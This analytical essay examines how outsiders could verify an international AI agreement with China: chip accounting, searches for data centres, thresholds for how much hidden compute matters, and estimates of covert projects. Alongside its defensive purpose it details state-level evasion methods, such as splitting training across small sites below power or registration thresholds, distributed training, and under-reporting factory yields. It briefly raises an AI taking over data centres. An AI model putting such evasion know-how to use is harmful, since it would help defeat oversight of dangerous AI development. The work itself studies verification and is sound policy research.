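President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies then sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 between December and May. Tencent alone could buy 150,000. These approvals would have been more than enough to meet Grunewald's forecast, which implied roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H200s.

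Very few of the approved H200s arrived. By May about ten companies had clearance, but none had received a chip. AsiaOne's *US says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that the "very small quantity" he described included exports to Hong Kong. The only large deliveries reported since then are the roughly 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received in August, about 2% of what Washington had approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

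Grunewald's forecast was therefore far too high on imports. It also looks too low on Huawei, since 25% of his total is at most about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate is three times that. Part of the gap is definitional, because Epoch AI includes chips that use foreign memory or foreign dies. But Grunewald also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, and Huawei appears to have partly avoided this by designing a chip that doesn't use such memory. The two errors roughly cancel, so China may well have acquired about as much compute in 2026 as he expected. But almost all of it is Chinese or smuggled, and outsiders are even less likely to be able to check those chips than legally imported ones.

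### Coverage in three cases

By the end of 2026, China should have about 2.9 million H100e on its territory. This is the 2.0 million it had at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, plus Huawei's 880,000 from 2026. The total leaves out smuggling in 2026 and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, and it does not subtract chips that have worn out.

The table shows coverage in three cases. In the first, outsiders verify none of those chips. In the second, all 879,000 approved chips arrive and outsiders can verify them. In the third, outsiders can also verify every chip that China had legally imported before. An H200 or an MI325X counts as one H100e in the table. The last two cases are hypothetical, because outsiders do not yet verify any of these imports.

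| Case | Verified (H100e) | Unverified (H100e) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the present stock | 0 | 2.9 million | 0% |
| All approved new imports | 0.88 million | 2.9 million | 23% |
| All legal imports, past and new | 1.34 million | 2.4 million | 35% |

The first row is close to the actual situation. In the second, coverage rises to 23%, but the number of unverified chips stays the same. If China imported only 200,000 H200s, roughly the number Beijing was considering, coverage would be about 6%.

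Only the third case shrinks the unverified remainder, because it brings in chips that China already has. Even then, about 65% of the compute would lie outside verification, and smuggling would still be the main source of uncertainty. Across Epoch AI's range, the remainder would vary from 2.1 million to 3.4 million H100e, while coverage would fall only from 39% to 28%. If outsiders could somehow also verify every smuggled chip, coverage would reach 53%, and the remaining 1.8 million H100e would all be of Chinese design.

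A government could make its coverage figure look better by including rented chips. If monitoring abroad covered all 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates, coverage would rise from zero to 26% without anyone checking a chip in China.

Over a longer period, coverage will approach the verified share of each year's new chips, regardless of what happens to the old ones. Ignoring smuggling, if China imported 879,000 verified H100e every year and Huawei stayed at its 2026 output, coverage would approach 50%. With imports of 200,000 a year, it would approach 19%. With 20,000 a year, the number that ByteDance and Tencent received in August, it would approach about 2%.

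## How much compute could stay hidden

Outsiders cannot check the domestic processors in the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, but they know the centre exists because it advertises for customers. They could estimate its size from its buildings and power supply, and inspectors could visit if China agreed. A few thousand chips in an unmarked building would be harder to verify, because outsiders cannot ask to see chips they don't know about.

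An unverified chip is *known* if outsiders know roughly where it is, and *hidden* if they do not. If K is the known amount and H the hidden amount, the unverified remainder is

U = K + H

China has not declared its chips to anyone, so for now outsiders can estimate U but can locate only some of the chips in it. The distinction between K and H would matter more if China signed an agreement and declared its data centres. Inspectors could then verify the declared sites one by one, which would shrink K but not H, and a covert project would run on the chips in H.

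Outsiders can put an upper limit on H by accounting or by searching. To account for chips, they start from the number that exist and subtract those that inspectors have found. To search, they look for the buildings, electricity, purchases and people that hidden chips need.

### Counting chips from the factory

In its simplest form, the account is

H = made at home + imported − exported or scrapped − found

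Suppose records show that a state made or imported chips totaling 3 million H100e, of which 100,000 have worn out. Inspectors find 2.6 million. The remaining 300,000 may be hidden, or the records may be wrong. If the records could be off by 200,000 in either direction, the hidden stock could be anywhere from 100,000 to 500,000.

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the estimate of China's compute, since Epoch AI's range for it is 1.3 million H100e wide. Inspectors could avoid estimating it, because Nvidia knows how many chips it made. They could subtract every Nvidia chip found outside China from that total and treat the rest as possibly inside. But this would take a worldwide census. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's shares, so a 2% error in the census would be 400,000 H100e.

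Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, nevertheless prefer counting chips to looking for data centres. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI and that also produced the draft treaty described earlier. They argue that a capable state could probably hide a data centre large enough to matter. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, whereas most data centres have little to do with AI and some run classified networks that no government would open to inspectors. Finally, the chip supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to watch.

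Inspectors would first establish a baseline by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. They would then follow each new chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately, because they need access but no new technology. They also urged governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists, for instance by following the resale of H100s throughout 2025. A government that did not keep those records at the time will find them hard to reconstruct.

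According to a later MIRI post on covert projects, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only two or three plants are likely to support the process that most AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could install cameras in the plants, count components at each stage and confirm that workers destroy the defective ones. MIRI expects these measures to catch effectively all new chips and the vast majority of existing ones.

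NIPP (2026), a think tank that works on American defence policy, calls it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that a treaty can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over inputs such as compute, factories and talent. This objection is weaker against chip accounting than against a cap on AI itself, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them. But chips have many more innocent owners than weapons do, so if 300,000 chips are unaccounted for, some may belong to universities and small firms that never reported them. Scher and Thiergart suggest paying such owners to move their chips into large data centres, so that fewer chips would be missing for innocent reasons.

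### What nuclear inspectors learned

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the record of non-proliferation safeguards with those of two other kinds of treaty. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites, and some added declarations and visits. For nuclear test bans, a network of 300 sensor stations detects the waves and particles that an explosion releases.

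In each category, Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest system in wide use. The older safeguards that missed Iraq's programme failed repeatedly, but in every case somebody discovered the weapons programme, or the state gave it up, before it produced a bomb. The record of the strongest systems is encouraging but limited, because they faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

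Baker notes that inspectors looking for secret plants also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, as they did in North Korea. A chip account would need the same support, because it could show that 300,000 H100e were missing but not which building to inspect.

Finished chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because each is a single object with its own serial number, whereas plutonium dissolved in acid has to be measured, with some error each time. But hidden nuclear work tends to be easier to recognise than hidden computing. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, while a data centre running covert training gives off heat and draws electricity much like any other busy data centre.

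Baker concludes that, with preparation, verifying AI treaties could become no harder than problems states have already managed. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states could also agree to disclose where their data centres are. But Baker's conclusion applies to cutting-edge chips with built-in verification mechanisms, which excludes most of the chips now in China, and it assumes that states can't use ordinary chips to evade verification.

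He also advises building an incomplete system early, with powers that officials can extend quickly. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

### Searching for data centres

Whether a search succeeds depends mostly on how many chips a site holds. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to stand out. One estimate they cite is that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Another is that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. So most unexplained 6-megawatt buildings an analyst found would not be hidden AI data centres.

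Cooling equipment may be a better clue, since some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling. But other powerful chips are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise the difference fairly easily. Detection also gets harder over time because chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After three years, the same computing power would need about 1.5 megawatts instead of 6.

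A state could also divide a large project among many sites. Scher and Thiergart use the example of 100,000 H100s split into 20 data centres of 5,000. Even if this made a training run 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

Splitting a project across more sites, however, gives searchers more chances to find one, just as splitting it into more jobs gives inspectors more chances to see one on a verified chip. With 20 sites and an independent 5% chance of noticing each, searchers would notice at least one 64% of the time, or 18% of the time if the chance for each were 1%. A stock of a million H100s would need 200 such sites and about 1.2 gigawatts, and even a 1% chance for each site would expose at least one 87% of the time. The chances would not really be independent, because the same officials would protect all the sites in the same way. Still, a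 search is much more likely to rule out a million hidden chips than 20,000.

People may expose a hidden site before its electricity use does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on the workforce: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each of these three independently had a 50% chance of exposing a covert project, together they would have an 87.5% chance. That is just short of the 89% needed for a government that finds nothing to lower its suspicion from 50% to 10%.

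The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail for different reasons. A state that tells each engineer as little as possible weakens all three at once, because whistleblowers, interviewees and foreign spies' sources all know less. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also recommends combining methods because none is foolproof, and warns that governments may see the more intrusive ones as a threat to their sovereignty.

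MIRI suggests monitoring AI researchers. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI's author guesses that without the best 500 researchers, frontier algorithms would progress at about a third of the present rate. Inspectors could try to check that no group of that size was working on a secret project. Scher and Thiergart also find the idea promising, though it raises privacy problems. MIRI acknowledges that it works less well as AI systems take over research from people. A covert project that only ran or adapted an existing model would also need far fewer experts.

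Procurement records help identify careless buyers. C4ADS found a contract for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China, which said the server was for equipping smart classrooms. The researchers could find the contract because the university had published it. The managers of a covert project would have every reason not to publish theirs. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", meaning methods that work without the other state's consent. The public cannot tell how good the existing methods are.

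### An estimate of what China could divert

The most specific published estimate of a hidden stock comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, track down existing chips and inspect each other's data centres. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". To write it, the group had to estimate how much compute China could hide before the deal took effect.

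A supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e. These figures come from forum discussion that quotes the supplement.

That median is more than half of all the compute in China at the end of 2026, so it cannot apply to a deal signed today. It comes from a scenario in which the world has around 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, about ten times the total at the end of 2025. Converting the estimate makes it easier to compare with present stocks.

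| | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 0.1% | 0.75% | 1.4% |
| Amount if the world has 200 million H100e | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Amount if the world has 20 million H100e | 20,000 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| Share of China's own compute, if China has 9% of the world's | 1% | 8% | 16% |

Only the 0.1%, the 1.4% and the 1.5 million are the group's estimates. The other figures are calculated, and the last row combines figures from different dates. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 9% of the world's compute. The last row would range from 2% to 28% if that share had fallen to 5% by the time of a deal, and from under 1% to about 9% if it had risen to 15%.

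The choice of denominator has already caused confusion. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario but is not listed as a co-author, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and then that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at inspected sites. The second claim doesn't follow if the untraced 1.5% is a share of the world's chips, as in the supplement. China could then be hiding 1.5 points of its 9% share, and the United States could be confident about only 83% of China's compute.

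Alexander argues that the search would be easy because modern data centres can use a power station's worth of electricity and companies such as Nvidia and TSMC keep customer records. A forum summary of the scenario, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. But companies build large sites because they are cheaper, and a state preparing to cheat would accept the higher cost of smaller ones. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, since the customer on record is often a front.

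The group's estimate looks low for a deal signed now and more plausible for one signed after several years of rapid growth in legal, well-recorded chips. The smuggled chips already in China made up 3% of world compute in 2025, more than twice the top of the group's range. If a deal had begun then, the United States would have had to locate more than half of them to bring the hidden share down to 1.4%, even if China had hidden nothing else. That might be possible, because selling these chips is legal inside China and many probably belong to companies with no reason to hide them. By 2029 the same chips would be only about 0.3% of a world total of 200 million H100e.

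The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. It counts only what China could take without leaving *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might well have grounds for suspicion and could ask for an inspection. It leaves out the chance that someone would find the chips later, during the years China would have to run them in secret. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median, and the group thinks outsiders would very likely detect a project of that size eventually. The group's confidence depends partly on future inventions such as reliable lie detectors, which may not arrive.

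The estimate is a judgement, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. A one-year head start may also be too short, because arms-control negotiations often last several years and a government could start setting chips aside when it first thought a deal was likely.

MIRI's own guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape its proposed agreement, though the author writes that "nobody knows". That is close to the AI Futures range at the 2025 scale, although MIRI's figure is not limited to China. The similarity is weak confirmation, because both figures are rough guesses by people with similar views. Still, both groups favour strict agreements, and neither claims that verification would find everything.

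MIRI adds that the hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, because the owner could not replace them. If 10% of the chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would fall below 300,000 after five years. The 10% rate is only an illustration, and MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last.

MIRI's confidence also depends on its assumption that governments would accept intrusive inspections once they believed that superhuman AI threatened everyone's survival. It therefore considers only whether the inspections would work. Governments that wanted an agreement for more ordinary reasons would probably accept fewer inspections, leaving more chips hidden.

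### Training on scattered chips

MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. An evader could use many clusters that each stay below the limit and connect them over the internet.

In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on different data and exchange results less often than usual, so they can use slower links. The treaty already banned networks of this kind, but a ban is hard to enforce when each site looks harmless. An owner whose small cluster was discovered could say that it wasn't connected to any other.

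MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests this threat with a simulator that uses published small-scale experiments to predict how well larger networks would train. MIRI then expanded its definition of the clusters that owners must register to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit on arithmetic speed alone had allowed memory-heavy clusters of chips like the H20, which have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale training run and means it would need five times as many sites.

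An evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to install and repair the equipment. MIRI argues that nobody could be sure all of them would stay silent, and that an inspection of one site might reveal links to the rest. It considers the evader highly unlikely to succeed.

How persuasive this is depends on how likely insiders are to report the network. If it needed 1,000 technicians and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, at least one would almost certainly do so that year. If each had a 0.01% chance, which may be more realistic where the state punishes leaks severely and foreign inspectors are hard to reach, the chance of any report that year would be only about 10%. The simulator's results are also extrapolations to scales that nobody has tried.

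Tens of thousands of tiny sites would suit a company or a criminal group that needs each one to look legal. A government can keep outsiders away from a military base, so it could use a few dozen medium-sized sites and employ far fewer people. The memory rule wouldn't hinder a government much, because it wouldn't register those sites anyway. Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 data centres therefore matters more for a rival state, and inspectors would have to rely on chip accounting and intelligence to find them.

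### Factories that the rival controls

The accounting method works best when the factories are outside the country being checked. Chinese officials cannot change Nvidia's or TSMC's records, and the companies' governments can order the companies to disclose them. For chips made in China, outsiders would depend on records kept by the state they were checking.

Alexander thinks that controlling the supply of new chips would be easy, since so few companies make them and the United States and China could instruct all of those companies. This holds as long as both governments want to comply. MIRI lists chokepoints in chip production but notes that China's growing domestic supply chain is an exception. Chinese factories make Huawei's processors without ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and about a million of them need no foreign high-bandwidth memory.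 So foreign suppliers' records will be less useful for verification each year.

Disagreement about past output shows how large the error could be. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for one year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. Part of the gap exists because the higher figures include processors that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a front. But a gap of 500,000 Ascends is equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100e, as large as the top of the AI Futures range at the 2025 scale.

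Inspectors inside a factory would do better, though they would still have to check how many chips fail. Chip factories always produce some defective parts, and only the operator knows exactly how many. Suppose a factory starts 2 million processors and reports that 40% are usable. If the true figure is 50%, it has made 1 million good processors but declared only 800,000. An inspector would notice only by testing the rejects or watching their destruction. This is why MIRI wants spot checks at every stage, not just a count of finished chips.

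Scher and Thiergart note that many approaches to verification work only if secret chip production is infeasible. Building an entire advanced factory in secret may be close to infeasible, given the equipment and specialists it needs. Under-reporting the output of a known factory is a smaller deception, and the best time to do it is before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could count every processor the factory made from the first day of a deal. For earlier years, they could only compare the factory's own books with outside estimates as far apart as those for Huawei.

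## How few unverified chips are enough to matter

An error of 300,000 H100e in the estimate of Huawei's past output could make an agreement fail or make no difference, depending on how many chips a forbidden project needs. Nuclear inspectors faced the same kind of question about plutonium and answered it by setting the weight that would matter.

### A threshold stated as an amount

The IAEA calls that weight the *significant quantity*. Its 2022 glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines it as roughly the amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium, more than the 5 kilograms Mian and colleagues assumed for an Indian warhead, partly because the IAEA allows for material lost in making a weapon.

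The significant quantity doesn't grow with the size of a state's nuclear industry. Suppose inspectors have accounted for 99.9% of a state's plutonium. If the state has one tonne, at most 1 kilogram is missing, far too little for a bomb. If it has 100 tonnes, 100 kilograms could be missing, enough for twelve bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors who reported only the percentage would make the two states look equally safe.

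The amount depends on how much work the material still needs. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which a state can use directly in a weapon, and 75 kilograms in uranium enriched below 20%, which the state would have to enrich further first. Similarly, a project needs more chips if they are scattered or poorly connected.

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for AI chips. It would have to include a period of time, because a few chips can do as much computation as many if they run for longer.

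### How long a forbidden run would take

Engineers measure a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. If a run needs F operations and a project has N chips that each do s useful operations a second, the run takes

T = F / (N × s)

seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they reach 40% of that peak. Then s is 4 × 10^14.

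The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On 100,000 H100s it would take

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

or about 145 days. On 660,000, Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China, it would take about 22 days.

The formula also gives the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. A project needs about 40,000 chips to finish such a run in a year, 160,000 to finish in three months, and 13,000 to finish in three years. Governments that want any secret run of this size to take at least a year must therefore limit the chips available for it to about 40,000.

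Forty thousand chips would be 2% of a stock of 2 million, roughly what China had at the end of 2025, so outsiders would need to verify 98% of the stock. If the stock grew to 20 million, 40,000 chips would be 0.2% of it, and outsiders would need to verify 99.8%. If they still verified 98%, 400,000 chips would be unverified, enough to finish the run in about five weeks.

Unexplained time on verified chips also counts towards the 40,000. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work on about 2 million verified chips, the unexplained 1% is equivalent to nearly 20,000 chips. That leaves about 20,000 for unverified chips, so the required coverage rises to 99%. With a stock of 20 million, unexplained time of 0.2% would use up the whole allowance.

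A project of this size could be hard to find. At the power use Scher and Thiergart assume, 40,000 H100s would need about 48 megawatts. A state could split that among eight 6-megawatt sites, which they consider too small to stand out.

Epoch AI also estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours, which allows a rough check on the formula. That is about 102 days on 100,000 chips, or a year on 28,000. The formula gives a different figure because it assumes that chips reach 40% of their peak speed, while the hours imply about 56%. Neither figure is precise, since Epoch AI based the hours on what is known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. It estimates that the run cost $490 million, which would not deter a large state.

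### Where the limit is set

The number of unverified chips that matters depends heavily on the size of the training run that an agreement forbids. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many other models, with varying confidence. It has good evidence for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, but calls its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. The last row of the table assumes that the largest runs kept growing after Grok 4 at Epoch AI's long-run rate of about fivefold a year, which would make them about ten times the size of Grok 4's by the end of 2026.

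| Size of run | Operations | Chips needed to finish in a year | Required coverage, stock of 2 million | Required coverage, stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 12,000 | 99.4% | 99.94% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 400,000 | 80% | 98% |

A high limit is easier to verify because breaking it takes more hidden chips, but it also permits more capable models. Governments may come under pressure to raise a low limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A limit at that level would affect many ordinary commercial products by the end of the decade, and a secret project could exceed it in a year with about 8,000 chips.

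Operations are also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of CSET says that xAI spent heavily on Grok and "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". If he is right, a more skilled developer could match Grok 4 with fewer operations, so fewer than 40,000 hidden chips would be enough to matter.

### What the calculation assumes

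The formula treats all the chips as one pool. The smuggled chips in China belong to many owners, and some are surely in small batches that would be hard to gather. But even if the government could collect only a tenth of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates, it could finish the Grok 4 run in about 220 days. If spreading the work over 20 sites made training take 30% more compute, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the number of chips needed would rise from 40,000 to about 52,000.

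The calculation also assumes that the chips are networked well enough to reach 40% of peak speed. Huawei's chips might not reach that speed, and at 20% of peak, a project using them would need 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascends suggests that Huawei's chips could have a worse problem than low speed, since a run that keeps failing never finishes however many chips it has.

Counting in H100e hides some differences between chips. Epoch AI converts smuggled chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the formula uses the H100's 16-bit speed. This conversion works for chips that, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit, but it overstates the training value of chips that are fast only in 8-bit. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* uses processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Developers who managed to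 do most of their training in 8-bit could cut the 40,000 figure to as few as 20,000.

A chip's advantage also depends on the workload. IFP compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the older H200 and found that they performed nearly equally on many inference jobs, but that Blackwell had an advantage of up to five times on the jobs that suit it best. For training, IFP put the advantage at 1.5 times, which a buyer of H200s could make up by paying 50% more. So two stocks with the same total in H100e could train a model at considerably different speeds.

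A larger omission is the chips used before the final run, when developers test many ideas on smaller models. Epoch AI compared the compute spending reported by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the size of the final runs for the models they released soon afterwards. It found that final runs account for a minority of research spending on compute, a result listed in *Our latest work*. If the share were a third, a project starting from nothing would need about 120,000 chips to finish everything in a year. A project that already knew a good recipe could skip most of the experiments and need closer to 40,000.

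Most of these corrections raise the number of chips needed for a secret run, perhaps to 100,000 or more. China will have about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2026, none of it verified, so even the largest correction would not justify claiming that China lacks the chips for such a run.

### The argument from relative size

The AI Futures Project is less worried about a much larger hidden stock. In its scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research and development. By the formula, 500,000 chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in 29 days. The group still expects the covert project to progress slowly, because compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have far less than its legal rivals once had.

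If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, a run at the start of 2029 would take about 1.4 × 10^29 operations. By the formula, the covert project would need 22 years to match it with 500,000 chips. A run that large may be possible for a government working openly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that a national project pooling America's chips could carry out about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

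According to a reply on behalf of the scenario's authors in the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The authors give it about a 10% chance of secretly producing an AI at the level of the best human experts before 2040. They think the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then, so they see the hidden chips as the smaller danger. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a hidden 1.5% of compute would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce a decisive advantage.

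Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer some independent support. They studied the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on how long it takes a person. The horizon and the compute behind AI both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, compute is also used to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and they derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. A covert project can't buy more chips, so on this view its own progress would nearly stop, and it would improve mainly by learning from others. But they call their experimental evidence limited, and their model assumes that AI systems can't speed up their own development without more compute.

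Comparing unverified chips with the world's total can understate how much they matter, because no single developer uses all of that compute. About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The chips smuggled into China made up 3% of the world's compute, but by Epoch AI's estimate they were comparable to everything xAI had at the time, when it had already trained Grok 4.

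### Where the two arguments part

At present the two arguments lead to almost the same number. In the AI Futures scenario, the covert project has 0.25% of the world's compute, which would be 50,000 of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. A thirtieth of what the three leading labs had on average would be at most about 44,000. Both are close to the 40,000 needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in a year, so under either argument, verification would have to cover 97.5% to 98% of the chips of a rival that has 2 million.

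The absolute and relative limits on unverified chips diverge as stocks grow. Suppose the world reaches 200 million H100e and the rival still has a tenth of them, or 20 million. If the goal is to prevent the rival from secretly training a model like Grok 4, its unverified stock must stay under 40,000 H100e, which requires 99.8% coverage. If the goal is to keep that stock small compared with everyone else's compute, it can grow to 500,000 H100e and coverage can stay at 97.5%.

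Whether the absolute number of hidden chips or the ratio is the right measure depends on the danger a government has in mind. Some models may be dangerous no matter what anyone else has, for example because they can help an ordinary person make a biological weapon. For those, the absolute number is the right measure. A government that mainly fears losing a military or economic lead should care more about the ratio, since its own better models could help it cope with a weaker secret one.

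The ratio also offers protection only while the legal labs keep advancing. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant proposed destroying much of the world's chip supply chain so that a pause could last for generations. A defender of the scenario replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while legal AI kept improving, but might gain a large one after a shutdown. By 2040 such a project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress.

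The proponent of the shutdown answered that spies would very likely find the project, that most of its chips would fail within about five years, and that a clever AI could do less harm in a world without many robots or data centres to take over. These are good reasons to think a hidden project might fail under a shutdown, but they depend on detection and a weak surrounding economy, so they don't justify measuring coverage by share. A stricter agreement needs higher coverage because it gives up the lead that makes a small unverified remainder tolerable.

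### If algorithms leak

Suppose a researcher discovers how to train a given model with a tenth of the operations. If everyone learns the method, the covert project stays as far behind the legal labs as before, but it needs only 4,000 chips instead of 40,000 to match Grok 4 in a year. If only the covert project has the method, its thirtyfold disadvantage in chips also becomes effectively threefold. Leaks from legal labs can therefore make an absolute limit on unverified chips too high, and secret discoveries by the covert project can do the same while also weakening the argument that relies on its relative disadvantage.

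Researchers disagree about how likely a small project is to make such discoveries. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, and estimated the operations and hardware that went into developing each one. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically, even if they capped hardware at eight H100s or total operations at what it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

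Barnett's result fits awkwardly with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which growth in compute drives better algorithms. This may be partly because some improvements take more compute to develop than others. Barnett found that the compute behind the more compute-intensive ones doubled each year, so a covert project might find the ideas that need little compute and miss those that only show up at scale. His catalogue also covers only what successful developers ended up using, so it doesn't show how much work went into ideas that failed. The evidence probably favours a covert project making some algorithmic progress, at an uncertain rate.

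The AI Futures Project tries to limit the problem by having legal developers advance mostly through more chips, because ideas can leak more easily than hardware. But its scenario also requires labs to publish their research, which would give new methods to any covert project with access to it. The group reasons that companies have less incentive to invest in discoveries they must share with competitors. One critic in the same discussion thought this overstated the disincentive, because a company would still gain from being first. Another participant reported that a member of the group had since agreed on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

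### If someone copies a model

A state that steals a finished model or downloads a published one can skip training and needs only enough chips to hold the model in memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. The 40,000 chips that would take a year to repeat Grok 4's training could hold 1,600 copies of such a model on the first day.

Copying also weakens the relative argument, since it removes the covert project's delay in a single step. The AI Futures Project proposes keeping the parameters of the best models inside monitored data centres, where anyone may use the models but nobody may remove the parameters. A covert project could still use the legal models for its research. The group thinks that monitoring users' queries would make this very hard to do unnoticed, although the monitoring would have to pick out disguised research questions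 from a huge number of ordinary ones.

In *distillation*, a partial form of copying, developers train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. This usually takes much less compute than building the same abilities from scratch, so the covert project could use far fewer than 5 × 10^26 operations and still produce a good model.

### As training gets cheaper

Training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations every year. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the largest runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and about a million times as much effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. That implies a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone, or about 2.7-fold a year if spread evenly over seven years.

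At that rate, a project that needed 40,000 chips for a year to match Grok 4 would need about 15,000 a year later, 2,000 after three years and 300 after five. A hidden stock of 40,000 chips would shrink much more slowly. If a tenth failed each year, about 24,000 would still work after five years, roughly 80 times as many as the project would need. The rate is only a projection from 2024 and could slow down, but it would have to slow a great deal before the stock shrank faster than the number of chips needed.

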